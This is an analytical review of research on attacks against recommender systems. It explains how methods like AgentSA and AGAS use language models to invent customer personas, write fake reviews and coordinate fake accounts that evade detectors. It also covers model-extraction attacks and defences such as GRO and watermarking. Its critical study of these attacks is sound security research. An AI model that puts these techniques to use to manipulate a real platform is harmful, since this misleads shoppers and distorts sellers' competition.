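An attacker who can't collect any user histories can ask a language model what the fans of an item tend to like. These models learn from text that includes reviews, forum posts and reading lists, where people often mention several things they enjoy. Someone promoting a children's fantasy novel could ask which other books its readers would probably buy, and get a plausible answer without seeing any purchase data. *CheatAgent* (2025), which attacks recommenders built on language models, argues that this general knowledge can overcome the limitations of attacks trained by reinforcement learning.

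A language model may be able to name a film's director but not what else the film's fans watch. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) is a benchmark that tests knowledge of items and knowledge of tastes separately, using data on shopping, films and music. An attacker mostly needs knowledge of tastes, which helps to find an item whose fans might also want the target item.

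### How AgentSA invents a customer

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent4SR, an attack based on this idea. The conference version, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), renames the attack AgentSA and reports the same results.

The attacker starts with the target item's title and category. In one example, the target is a large high-definition screen. The language model describes the item, then invents a persona who would strongly prefer it, with an age, gender, job, interests, dislikes and reviewing habits. The attacker then prompts the model to check whether this persona would like the screen. If the answer is no, the model writes a new persona. The attacker generates more personas than necessary and has the model select a varied group, so that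 the accounts don't all look alike.

This check is limited because the same model generates and approves the persona. If the model misrepresents who buys these screens, it will probably approve a persona with the same error. AgentSA never compares its personas with real buyers.

Each fake account gives the target the top rating and a favourable review. Then, over several rounds, the platform shows the account batches of items, and the model picks, rates and reviews the ones that suit the persona. To keep the account consistent, each prompt includes the three earlier ratings or reviews most relevant to the new item, and the three most recent. The length of the history varies because some personas are more inclined to write reviews than others.

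Reviews of other items also help promote the target. Before generating a review of a game controller, the model identifies features that the controller shares with the target screen. Both are peripheral devices and offer an immersive experience, so the model mentions these features in the review. A recommender that uses review text may then treat people who like the controller as likely buyers of the screen.

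AgentSA needs no interaction table and no probe accounts. It does use the recommender's output, because its accounts choose from what the platform shows them, but it never checks whether the target item is rising in the rankings. This saves many queries, but the attacker can't tell whether a persona was a bad choice.

### Results on three small datasets

Gu and colleagues tested AgentSA on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. To limit the cost, they used one year of data for each category. The book data has 3,441 users and the pet data has 880. They added fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users, or about 172 for books, 135 for car products and 44 for pet supplies, and promoted ten randomly chosen items in each dataset.

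The table gives AgentSA's HR@10, then that of the best older attack in the same test. Two of the recommenders use only ratings. The two "dual-tower" models also use reviews, and differ in when they combine the text with the other data. The last row gives an average item's hit ratio, which is ten divided by the number of items in the catalogue if every user gets a list of ten.

| Recommender | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
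|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (matrix factorization) | 0.1891 vs 0.1886 | 0.0618 vs 0.0320 | 0.0934 vs 0.1160 |
| NeuNMF (neural version) | 0.0548 vs 0.0438 | 0.0225 vs 0.0142 | 0.1885 vs 0.1575 |
| Dual-tower, early | 0.0112 vs 0.0074 | 0.0032 vs 0.0028 | 0.0269 vs 0.0232 |
| Dual-tower, late | 0.0063 vs 0.0057 | 0.0031 vs 0.0033 | 0.0210 vs 0.0205 |
| Average item | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0192 |

AgentSA had the highest hit ratio in 10 of the 12 tests and raised the target's predicted rating the most in 11 of 12. Its results are more consistent than those of any older attack, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know which recommender the shop runs.

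Some of AgentSA's wins are tiny, though. On books with NMF, its lead of 0.0005 amounts to fewer than two people out of 3,441. The runner-up was a simplified segment attack, which also beat AgentSA on pet supplies by 0.1160 to 0.0934. Its fake accounts gave top ratings to the most popular items and the lowest ratings to random ones, so the attacker didn't need to know what any particular group liked. The same attack did badly against NeuNMF, so it isn't a reliable choice for an attacker either.

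A better test of AgentSA would have compared it with a proper segment attack, which uses items that one group of customers likes. A language model could suggest such items in response to a single prompt. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether AgentSA's personas and memory achieve more than a short list of related products would.

The scores on the dual-tower models are also very low. For car products, the target items did not score noticeably higher than the average item under AgentSA or any older attack. The targets may still have gained, since popular items take up most places in recommendation lists, so a typical item starts below the average. But Gu and colleagues don't report the hit ratios before the attack.

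In ablation tests on the book data, replacing the personas AgentSA infers from the target with random ones lowered HR@10 from 0.0112 to 0.0078 on the early dual-tower model and from 0.0063 to 0.0044 on the late one. Matching the persona to the item seems to help, though the difference is only about 12 people on the early model and seven on the late one. This comparison did not include the rating-only recommenders, where the attack had its largest effects.

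Most of the benefit of AgentSA's reviews came from repeating the target's features, which an attacker can read on the product page. On the early model, AgentSA scored 0.0072 with random numbers in place of reviews, 0.0078 with reviews that didn't deliberately mention those features, and 0.0112 with reviews that did.

### Does the model do best on books?

Gu and colleagues say that AgentSA works best on books, and suggest that this is because the language model contains more knowledge about them. Books are the only category in which AgentSA beat every older attack on both measures for all four recommenders. The explanation is plausible, since people write far more about novels than about products such as brake pads.

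The sizes of the leads don't fit this explanation very well. On the rating-only recommenders, AgentSA's hit ratio for car products was 93% higher than the best older attack's with NMF and 58% higher with NeuNMF. For books, it was 0.3% higher with NMF and 25% higher with NeuNMF. Books did show the largest lead on both dual-tower models, at 51% and 11%, so the language model's knowledge may help more with writing reviews than with choosing items. The datasets also differ in size and in how many ratings each item has, and either difference could affect the results.

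A better test would keep the dataset the same and change which books the model can recognise. Experimenters could replace each title with an invented one that fits the genre, or compare books published before and after the model's training data ends. If the attack worked just as well on the unfamiliar books, detailed knowledge of particular books would matter less than the ability to interpret a title and category.

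### AgentAttack and AGAS

Other researchers use language models mainly to plan the attack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the planner in *AgentAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a library of fake profiles made by older methods. One of these methods, AUSH, learns from the target's interaction table. If the library includes profiles made this way, AgentAttack needs that table too, and its language model's knowledge can't replace it. The attacker also retrains a surrogate recommender to weed out combinations of profiles that work poorly.

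AGAS, the attack that Nguyen and colleagues propose, builds profiles over as many as 18 rounds. A language model called the coordinator assigns each fake account to explore, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target, or do nothing for a while. In the first few rounds, the coordinator tries promoting the target directly. If the target's rank improves, AGAS treats the recommender as similar to matrix factorization. Otherwise, it treats the recommender as graph-based. Later, the coordinator slows down if the platform seems to be ignoring its ratings, and it pauses or replaces accounts that look suspicious.

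The table shows part of the main comparison, which used unpopular target items. The figures are HR@10.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K, matrix factorization | MovieLens 100K, NeuMF | Netflix, NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0018 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| Random | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0020 |
| AUSH | 0.0106 | 0.0100 | 0.0045 |
| AgentSA | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.0065 |
| AgentAttack | 0.0136 | 0.0121 | 0.0069 |
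| AGAS | 0.0400 | 0.0350 | 0.0196 |

AgentSA beat AUSH in all ten tests on recommenders that don't use a graph. This is probably the best evidence that a language model can replace collected histories, because AUSH had the full table and AgentSA was designed to work without one. AgentSA also did about as well as AgentAttack, which scored higher in six of the ten tests and lower in four. However, these scores represent small numbers of people. On MovieLens 100K, AgentSA's score of 0.0127 would be about 12 of the 943 users, compared with ten for AUSH and four for the random attack.

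AGAS's large lead is harder to trust. In a second comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran the three attacks with several different language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS scored 0.0415, AgentAttack 0.0352 and AgentSA 0.0344. AGAS was therefore only 18% ahead of AgentAttack, although it had scored almost three times as high on MovieLens 100K with matrix factorization. Even with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, AgentSA scored 0.0178, higher than any of its results in the main comparison. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which dataset they used for the second comparison. Some of AGAS's original lead may come from how they set up the other attacks.

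The findings on detection conflict too. Gu and colleagues found that two detectors had more trouble with AgentSA than with any older attack. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, five other detectors caught between 74.5% and 91% of AgentSA's accounts, depending on the detector and dataset. They attribute this to the similar histories of accounts created from the same prompts. A program can detect that similarity by comparing 50 accounts, even though each one may convince a person who reads it alone.

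The same detectors caught only 26% to 34.5% of AGAS's fake accounts. But the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about half the accounts in the test were fake, which would be very unusual on a real platform. The detectors' accuracy on this attack was also just 33% to 40%, so reversing their classifications would have given better results, as with IndirectAD.

### What AGAS does with the interaction table

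Nguyen and colleagues need the clean interaction table to train the recommender in their simulation, but some steps of AGAS also seem to use it to design the attack, despite the black-box setting. AGAS gives an account more trust when its rating for an item is within one point of that item's usual rating. This is a fairly modest requirement, since many shops display average ratings. (Nguyen and colleagues define the table as containing only 0s and 1s, so the usual ratings must come from somewhere else or from an earlier version of the data.)

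To attack a graph-based recommender, AGAS looks for "bridge items" that connect the target to real users. It ranks candidates by how often people connected to the target have rated them, so this step needs a lot of information about users. A language model's knowledge of tastes would be most useful here, but AGAS appears to count real users' ratings instead. An outsider might estimate the counts from public reviews or from lists of what other customers viewed, but Nguyen and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would get them. When they removed this step, the attack became weaker against two graph-based recommenders and was less affected against NeuMF.

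The feedback may also give the attacker more information than a real platform would. AGAS tracks the target's average rank in the lists shown to some of its accounts. As with CopyAttack, an attacker would not see most of the target's rise in rank in a real shop, because the lists there are short.

AGAS may work without the table, since its attacker could ask the language model to choose bridge items from their titles. Until somebody repeats the tests this way, the results show what AGAS can do in a simulation where the histories are available, and are weaker evidence of what an attacker without them could do.

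### Knowledge in the training data

With AgentSA, the attacker doesn't need a dataset, but the attack still relies on external knowledge, which comes from the language model's training data. A platform that hides its users' histories can't remove the reviews and discussions that a model has already learned from. Much of that text was never on the platform. For example, people discuss novels in many places other than the bookshops that sell them.

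A language model's knowledge is also less reliable than a table of purchases. Like public reviews, it is biased towards what people like to write about, and the model may repeat stereotypes about who buys an item. Two products can sell together for reasons that hardly anyone mentions online, such as needing the same size of screw. An attacker with purchase histories can count how many people bought both items, but one relying on a language model has no easy way to check its confident answer.

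The experiments may also overstate what general knowledge can do, since MovieLens, the Netflix ratings and the Amazon reviews are public and may be in the model's training data. Testing on a private dataset, or one collected after the model was trained, would rule this out.

More capable models make the attacks stronger. In the second comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, AgentSA scored 0.0178 with Gemma 2 2B, 0.0306 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0344 with Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models usually know more, but they also follow instructions and plan better, so the improvement can't be attributed to knowledge alone. The strongest models in that comparison date from late 2025, and an attacker today could use better ones.

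### New and obscure items

A language model can help with a product that has no customers, where copying user histories fails. If the publisher of a first novel describes it as a cosy mystery set in a Welsh bakery, the model can suggest an audience and similar books based on that description and what it learned about older mysteries, even though the novel was not in its training data. A title and category would be enough for AgentSA to start.

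No experiment has tested this with a truly new item. Gu and colleagues removed every item with fewer than five interactions. They found that AgentSA worked better on the least popular 20% of the remaining items than on random ones. They attribute this to a few fake ratings having more influence on an item with little data, which doesn't show how much information the language model had about these items. A book that is unpopular in one year of Amazon data can also be well known elsewhere, so the model may still have information about it.

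How much the model can infer about an obscure product depends on the product's title. It can make a sensible guess about a phone charger's buyers if the title names the phones it fits, but it can infer almost nothing from an unknown brand and a part number. Gu and colleagues suggest that retrieval or extra training could strengthen the attack further. Either might help with products the model knows little about, but the attacker would then have to collect data again, as in the attack that retrieves real reviews for the model to imitate.

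The attacker also needs a model trained on information about the other items on the platform. AgentSA can choose only from the items its accounts are shown, and in the experiments more popular items were more likely to appear. This suits a bookshop, where the best-sellers are famous and probably include a few books for a fan of cosy mysteries. On a short-video site, the popular items may be only a week old and have uninformative titles. The model would have no prior information about the target or the videos around it, so its choices would be guesses based on any captions available.

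## Attacks that use only the recommender's own answers

An attacker can learn which items a site's recommender links to one another by reading what it recommends. These links already include last week's videos, which a language model may have no information about. Zhang and Chen consider this approach more practical than relying on external knowledge, which they think attackers can seldom get. PoisonRec tries out fake profiles and learns from the results. Data-free model extraction trains a copy of the recommender, and Reverse Attack works out which items the site treats as similar.

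### PoisonRec

In *PoisonRec*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) use a reinforcement-learning program that builds fake histories one item at a time, choosing each item based on the histories so far. The program receives its reward once the profiles are in the system. Like CopyAttack, it uses a tree to narrow down its options, but this tree holds items instead of users and has two branches at each fork, so selecting one of 4,096 items takes 12 choices. Song and colleagues report good results against eight recommendation algorithms on four datasets.

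The reward is the total number of times the platform recommends the target item, which outsiders can rarely see. A public view counter might be a substitute, but views also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the attack.

PoisonRec may work without the total. In the KGAttack experiments, it learned from 50 probe accounts instead and did nearly as well as the attack that also used metadata. But the target in those experiments was a frozen model whose recommendations changed soon after each injection.

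Slow feedback is harder to avoid. Zhang and Chen object that PoisonRec depends on the target being retrained, which an attacker can't trigger. If a platform retrains once a day, 100 rounds of learning take more than three months, during which real users' tastes change. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that reinforcement-learning attacks use data inefficiently and can be unstable in training, so 100 rounds may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues estimate the data needed as rounds × items × list length. For the 3,706 films in MovieLens-1M and lists of ten, that is about 37,000 recommendations per round.

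LOKI (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids the wait by training the program on a simulated recommender. But building the simulation requires the full interaction table, so the attacker again needs other people's histories.

### Extracting a model without data

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train a surrogate model without real user histories. The attacker learns from the target as it is, so at this stage they don't need to inject anything or wait for retraining.

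The method works on sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next item from the order of the previous ones. These models can respond to a history they have never seen, whereas ordinary matrix factorization has user vectors only for the users it trained on. Yue and colleagues leave attacks on matrix factorization to future work. Their attacker doesn't know the target's parameters or which items are popular, but has the item catalogue and, in the main tests, knows the type of model. For each history, the target returns a ranked list of 100 items.

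To create a history, the attacker starts with a random item, asks for recommendations, picks one from the list, adds it to the history and asks again. If the first item is a horror film, the history will probably fill up with films that the recommender associates with horror. The recommender has learned to predict how real histories continue, so the made-up histories come to resemble real ones.

The attacker then trains the surrogate to rank items as the target did. If s(i) is the surrogate's score for the item that the target put in place i, then

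loss = average of max(0, s(i+1) − s(i) + λ₁) over neighbouring places
+ average of max(0, s(random item) − s(i) + λ₂) over all places

For Steam, a video-game platform, λ₁ was 0.5 and λ₂ was 1. Suppose the surrogate scores the target's first item 3 and its second item 2. The first part of the loss is then max(0, 2 − 3 + 0.5) = 0, so this pair needs no correction. If the scores are swapped, this part is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and training adjusts the surrogate to reduce it. The second part of the loss trains the surrogate to score listed items at least 1 higher than random items from the catalogue.

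Yue and colleagues tested this on three types of recommender with 5,000 made-up histories per test. On average, 57% of the surrogate's top ten items were also in the target's top ten, compared with 45% when the histories were completely random. The overlap was 59% to 75% on MovieLens-1M and 67% to 72% on Steam, but only 29% to 43% on Amazon beauty products, where the average customer had nine items.

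Removing rare products and inactive customers from the beauty data made extraction easier. For one recommender, SASRec, agreement rose from 65% when every user and item had at least five interactions to 79% when they had at least eight. This suggests the surrogate is less reliable for obscure products, which are often the ones a seller most wants to promote.

Knowing the target model's type seems less important. NARM, the best surrogate, averaged 60% agreement across all three target types, slightly more than the 57% for surrogates of the same type as the target.

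### From the surrogate to fake profiles

Earlier attacks paired the target item with an item that its likely buyers already had. Yue and colleagues instead create fake histories that alternate between the target item and items that the surrogate scores as unlikely to go with it, so that the retrained recommender learns to predict the target item after almost anything. A history that repeats one item at every other position looks odd, so they suggest adding other items to disguise the pattern.

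They injected fake accounts equal to 1% of users to promote 25 items at the same time, and retrained the target once. The table shows NDCG@10 before and after the attack, averaged over the three recommenders. NDCG@10 is like the hit ratio but gives more credit for places near the top of the list.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Most popular 20% of items | Middle 60% | Least popular 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
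| MovieLens-1M | 60 | 0.207 → 0.256 | 0.036 → 0.056 | 0.007 → 0.022 |
| Steam | 3,345 | 0.317 → 0.341 | 0.011 → 0.020 | 0.000 → 0.004 |
| Amazon beauty | 402 | 0.256 → 0.422 | 0.027 → 0.220 | 0.004 → 0.119 |

As in the CopyAttack tests, each item competed with only 100 random ones, so an item ranked at random would score about 0.045. The attack raised the scores of unpopular films and games several-fold, but they remained below that level. It worked much better on beauty products, where the surrogate was least accurate.

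Yue and colleagues also planned the fake profiles on the target model itself, as if the attacker had stolen it, and got results similar to those with the surrogate. This fits the weak relationship between the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success. They conclude that the method of creating profiles may limit the attack more than the surrogate's quality does. If so, a more accurate surrogate would help little unless the attacker also found a better way to use it.

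The surrogate was more useful in a second attack, which adds a few items to a real person's history and needs no retraining. On Steam, two added items raised the average NDCG@10 from 0.070 to 0.381. But the attacker must be able to see and change that person's history, for example through malware on their device. Such an attacker is much more powerful than a seller with some fake accounts, and the person's history is external knowledge.

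### What 5,000 queries involve

The budget of 5,000 counts whole histories, but the attacker receives a new list after each item. The histories had up to 200 items for MovieLens and 50 for the other datasets, so the attacker collected up to a million lists for MovieLens and 250,000 for each of the others. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings, so the attacker made up roughly as many interactions as its real users had provided.

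These queries leave no trace in the simulation, but on a real website somebody has to enter each history, usually through an account. If each history needed its own account, the attacker would open 5,000 accounts to study a service with 6,040 users, then another 60 to carry out the attack. An attacker able to do that could skip the surrogate and use all 5,000 accounts for promotion. The histories would also enter the platform's data and might change the recommender the attacker was trying to copy.

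Extraction is more realistic on a large platform, where 5,000 accounts are a tiny share of the total. It is also easier if the site bases its recommendations on page views, since building a purchase history would cost money. Yue and colleagues found that extra queries helped a lot at first but little beyond a certain point, so fewer queries might be enough for a rough copy of the recommender.

### Choosing better queries

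*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose items from the recommendations. After a few items, the model summarises the tastes the history suggests, then picks new items to match. The attacker also creates histories of random items so that the surrogate learns about products the target seldom recommends.

The tests used Amazon beauty products, Amazon video games and Steam, with the same three types of recommender as before and 5,000 histories each. The table gives the average agreement between the surrogate's and the target's top ten over all nine combinations.

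| Source of the histories | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Random items | 63% |
| Yue and colleagues' method | 56% |
| The same, plus a few short real histories | 65% |
| Language model without random items | 60% |
| Language model and random items | 70% |
| The same, plus a few short real histories | 69% |
| A limited sample of real histories | 71% |

Random histories did better on average than the method of Yue and colleagues, who had found the opposite in their own tests. The reversal comes mostly from the beauty data, where their method agreed with the target on only 24% to 60% of items. The method may have missed most of the catalogue because it always chose from the recommendations.

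The random items also seem to account for much of the language model's success. Without them, the model did slightly worse than random histories alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the older method with random items added, so the language model may contribute less than the 70% suggests.

The last row shows that real histories produced a surrogate only slightly closer to the target than the best made-up ones did. To copy a recommender, then, an attacker who can ask it enough questions gains little from knowing what real customers did. Of the two methods in the table that add a few real histories, the older one improved by about nine percentage points, while the language model's result hardly changed.

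Zhao and colleagues put the language model's cost at $7.69 for one test, or about $38 if it chooses one item at a time. Neither figure includes the cost of accounts. The attacker also needs item titles, so the method uses public metadata and whatever the language model learned in training. The method requests lists of 100 items, and extraction was less accurate with shorter lists.

*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) tries to get more from each list by training the surrogate on continuous values rather than on order alone. It criticises order-only training for ignoring how strongly the target prefers one item to another and how users pay less attention to items further down the list.

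### Reverse Attack

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues train a surrogate on recommendation lists that the attacker collects from item pages or through fake accounts. The surrogate learns a vector for each item so that items the site recommends together have similar vectors.

For an item i, a recommended item j and another item k that the site did not recommend with i, the loss is roughly

−log σ(sim(i, j) − sim(i, k)) + w × max(0, m + log(N / rank of j) + distance(i, j)² − distance(i, k)²)

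Here sim is cosine similarity, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, m is a fixed margin and N is the number of items collected. The first part makes i more similar to j than to k. The second also puts j closer to i, by a wider margin if the site ranks j near the top. The weight w is larger when the surrogate ranks j too low. If the site uses star ratings, they also affect the loss.

To plan the attack, the program shifts the vectors until the target items are similar to many others. It then estimates which pairs of items would have to appear together more often to cause that shift. On a shopping site, each fake account clicks on ten of these pairs and 30 popular items.

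Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected lists from live websites but attacked only recommenders on their own computers. The table shows how much of each site's top ten the surrogate reproduced.

| Site | Items collected | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 81% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 80% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 74% |
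| MovieLens | 5,000 | 79% |

The Manhattan sample covered a quarter of the listings there, while the sample of all Amazon products covered about 0.014%. The surrogate's 74% success on all Amazon products is impressive for such a small sample, but it may not hold for products outside the sample. The test used items from the collected data, so the surrogate may already have trained on many of the lists it had to reproduce. For the top 20, its success on all Amazon products fell to 50%.

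Collecting the data was fairly slow but manageable. The researchers made at most four requests a minute. At that rate, opening 50,000 pages would take about nine days, and collecting a million lists, as in the MovieLens extraction test, would take almost six months. The researchers suggest focusing on one category, since more than three-quarters of the Amazon subcategories they checked had fewer than 10,000 items.

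For the local attacks, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues use "hit ratio" to mean the average share of top-10 list places that go to a group of target items, so these figures aren't comparable with the hit ratios of most other attacks. The table gives results for BPR, a matrix-factorization recommender, on MovieLens 100K.

| Attack | Fake accounts equal to 1% of users | 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0% | 3.9% |
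| Bandwagon | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Reverse Attack | 4.5% | 29.8% |
| PGA (white-box) | 6.0% | 36.5% |

Reverse Attack did about three times as well as the bandwagon attack with nine fake accounts, and about twice as well with 47. PGA, Li and colleagues' method, which requires knowledge of the algorithm and the full table, did better still, beating Reverse Attack in 27 of the 30 comparisons on matrix factorization. The paper's introduction nonetheless says Reverse Attack outperforms its white-box rivals. The gap was often modest, so the collected lists replaced much of the inside information that PGA uses.

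The attack also worked on other kinds of recommender. Against an item-based recommender on MovieLens-20M, it gave the target items 12% of the places at an attack size of 1%, compared with 2% for the random attack. But an attack of that size requires almost 1,400 accounts, because it is measured as a share of the dataset's users.

In a test on a recommender that retrained as new ratings arrived, the results stayed between 40% and 44% over ten rounds. But the attacker added fake accounts equal to 5% of users in every round, so the test doesn't show how long the effect of one attack lasts.

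### Public lists and other information the attacker needs

Public recommendation lists count as answers from the target, not as external knowledge. The distinction matters for privacy because these lists can reveal which products a platform's customers choose together, even if the platform hides every customer's history.

Reverse Attack uses a little external knowledge, although Zhang, Yuan and colleagues say it needs no information about items. Its fake profiles include popular items, rated at their average scores on sites that have ratings. Many sites publish which items are popular and their average scores.

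The attacks also differ in how much of the catalogue the attacker must know in advance. Reverse Attack can start without a full list of items because it finds them by following links. Extraction needs the full list to create random histories and to compare recommended items with others. Getting that list is easy for a small film site but could be a large project for a shop with hundreds of millions of products.

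The hardest requirement to meet is a recommender that responds to any history the attacker makes up. This is easy in an experiment, where a history is just an input to a program. On most consumer sites, a history belongs to an account or a browser, and the page mixes recommendations with advertisements and products on sale. The 2026 attack by Zhang, Duan and colleagues still assumes such a recommender, along with access to the full catalogue, in what they call a "realistic black-box setting". Only Reverse Attack was tested on lists shown by live sites.

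These attacks can do little with a new product. If the recommender has never seen the item, it won't appear in any list, and the surrogate learns nothing useful about it. The attacker could still find out how the site links older products and pair the new product with a similar older one. But choosing a similar product requires the new product's description or some other knowledge about it, as in the attacks based on metadata.

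### Training the target to mislead a copy

Zhang and Chen defend against extraction with Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), which changes the target's recommendations to mislead a surrogate trained on them. The platform trains a "student" model alongside the target to stand in for the attacker's surrogate, then looks for changes to the target's lists that would increase the student's loss.

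A ranked list is hard to adjust gradually because two items either swap places or don't. So GRO writes the list as a table, with a row for each place and a column for each item in the catalogue. A cell holds 1 if its item is in that place and 0 if not. This lets GRO calculate how a small change in any cell would affect the student's loss. For each place, it then finds the item that would increase that loss most.

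Simply showing those items would ruin the recommendations, and the same item might come up for several places. GRO instead adds a penalty to the target's training:

swap loss = average over places of max(0, score of the current item − score of the misleading item + margin)

total loss = target's usual loss + student's loss + λ × swap loss

The usual loss keeps the recommendations useful, the swap loss raises the scores of misleading items, and λ sets the balance between them. GRO makes training take longer, but it adds no work when a customer asks for recommendations, because the platform discards the student after training.

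Zhang and Chen tested GRO against the extraction method of Yue and colleagues, using 3,000 made-up histories. They compared it with shuffling or reversing each list, and show the hit ratios only as charts. On the two MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved more of the target's accuracy than either alternative and reduced the surrogate's accuracy the most. On Steam, GRO reduced the target's accuracy slightly more than the alternatives did, but shuffling and reversing failed to protect the target, because surrogates trained on those lists were about as accurate as the target or more accurate.

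GRO also worked when the surrogate was a different type of model from the student. With 1,000 histories, reversing the lists misled the surrogate about as well as GRO did, but it reduced the target's accuracy much more. With 5,000, reversal no longer protected the target, while GRO still did. The best value of λ varied between datasets without a clear pattern, so a platform would probably have to find it by running extraction attacks on itself.

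These tests measure how well the surrogate recommends items to real users, which is the right measure if the concern is a competitor stealing the model. It is less informative about attacks that use fake accounts, because Zhang and Chen don't use the misled surrogate to plan one. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that a poor surrogate can still be good enough to plan an attack. The tests of GRO also leave out Reverse Attack, which requires only knowing which items the site recommends together.

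### Noise, limits and watermarks

A simpler defence is to replace a tenth of every list with random items. Zhao and colleagues tried this on beauty products with NARM as the target. It lowered agreement with the target's top ten from 64% to 45% for their own attack and from 63% to 36% for random histories, but agreement stayed at 32% for the method of Yue and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues say the effect on customers is slight but give no figure, and one random product in every ten could be a noticeable loss for a shop. Showing shorter lists may hurt the shop less, since few people scroll through 100 recommendations.

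*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence that changes the system's answers when a query falls close to the boundary between two decisions, where the answers reveal most about the model. On synthetic data, three extraction methods copied an undefended model almost perfectly with 3,000 queries. With the defence, all three were less accurate after the same number of queries, but they kept improving with more. The defence therefore makes copying the model take more queries but does not rule it out, and strengthening it worsens the decisions that the system's users receive.

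A platform can also try to prove afterwards that somebody copied its model. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) argues for giving the recommendations a hidden pattern that survives in any surrogate trained on them. This could help in a dispute with a competitor who launches a copied recommender. It is little use against a seller who keeps the surrogate private, because the platform sees only the seller's fake accounts.

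## What platforms let outsiders see, and what attacks on live services needed

Besides their recommendations, some services let anyone see what named people have watched, read or bought, while others show almost nothing about their users. Zhang and Chen say that most platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and BBC News, now keep this information private. That is true of what people watch and read on those three services, but other sites exist partly so that people can share their tastes with strangers. An attacker can use those sites to learn about films, books and songs that many services offer.

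### What strangers can see

The table shows the usual position on seven services. Users can often change it in their settings.

| Service | One person's history | Facts about items |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Hidden, apart from comments and public playlists | View counts, comments |
| TikTok | Hidden, apart from comments and any likes or reposts the user shows | Numbers of likes and comments |
| Amazon | Purchases hidden; reviews visible unless the reviewer hides them | Best-seller ranks, ratings, related products |
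| Steam (games) | Games owned hidden by default; reviews visible | Ratings, player numbers, similar games |
| Goodreads (books) | Books and ratings visible unless the member restricts them | Ratings, reviews, similar books |
| Letterboxd (films) | Films watched and ratings mostly visible | Ratings, reviews, similar films |
| Last.fm (music) | Tracks played visible by default | Listener numbers, similar artists |

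Even the strictest services reveal some user activity. Someone who comments on two YouTube videos has probably watched both, so an attacker could get some idea of which videos the same people watch by comparing the commenters' names. Most viewers never comment, though, and those who do may have unusual tastes.

Some services show outsiders less about their users than they used to. In April 2018, Valve, which runs Steam, changed its settings so that strangers can see which games a person owns only if that person allows it. Steam Spy, a website that estimated games' sales from public lists of the games people owned, lost most of its data. YouTube made lists of liked videos private in December 2019, and the social network X did the same with lists of liked posts in June 2024.

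Letterboxd is much more open. A film's page links to members who have watched it, and their pages list the other films they have watched. Goodreads gives a similar view of readers. A publisher can't see what a rival novel's readers have bought on Amazon, but many of those readers list their books on Goodreads, which Amazon owns. Stricter settings on Amazon's store wouldn't hide those lists.

### Can outsiders find a buyer's other purchases?

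PC-Attack needs up to 10% of the target platform's data. Zeng and colleagues say an outsider can start with the popular products on the home pages of Amazon and Newegg, click on a product to find its buyers, and then open a buyer's page to see what else that person bought. Zhang and Chen disagree, saying that an attacker who can identify a customer from a review still "has no idea what other products the customer has purchased".

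Amazon doesn't publish a list of a product's buyers, so the attacker can find only those who wrote reviews. But a reviewer's name leads to a profile, which can list the person's reviews of other products, many of them marked as verified purchases. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues collected an average of more than 120 reviewed items per person for 999 of Amazon's most active reviewers.

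The claim is therefore partly true for buyers who review often and false for everyone else. Zeng and colleagues show the two sites' lists of popular products but no buyer's page from either, so their evidence for Newegg is especially weak. They also never collected data this way, since their experiments used existing datasets, in which every Amazon "buyer" had written a review.

### Limits on automated collection

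An attacker who wants thousands of histories needs a program to collect them, and several services have made this harder. In December 2020, Goodreads stopped giving new developers access to its API, the official channel through which programs request data. X ended free access to its API in 2023. That same year, YouTube removed the API function for finding related videos. Spotify closed its lists of related artists to new apps in November 2024. Around that time, Amazon began requiring visitors to sign in to read more than a few of a product's reviews.

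Programs can still read ordinary web pages, though large services generally forbid this and try to block it. Zhang and Chen call collecting data this way extremely time-consuming and doubt the quality of the results. Their objection is strong against an attack that needs 10% of a large platform's data, but much weaker against one that needs only a sample of what one novel's fans read, because a person could look through 50 Goodreads profiles in an afternoon.

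An attacker may need only the lists of related items, as in Reverse Attack by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues. An API limit slows down collecting these lists, but a platform can't hide them from attackers without also hiding them from customers.

### Public datasets

An attacker may not need to collect any data, because companies and researchers have published large sets of user histories. Netflix released one for its prize competition in 2006. The University of Minnesota publishes ratings from MovieLens, its film-recommendation site, and researchers at the University of California, San Diego have collected reviews from Amazon and Steam. More recently, Microsoft released MIND, a dataset of clicks on its news service, and Yandex released Yambda, a dataset of listening on its music service.

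| Dataset | Contents | Age | Item names kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | 100 million ratings from about 480,000 people | Ends in 2005 | Yes |
| MovieLens 32M | 32 million ratings from about 200,000 people | Ends in 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571 million reviews from about 54 million people | Ends in 2023 | Yes |
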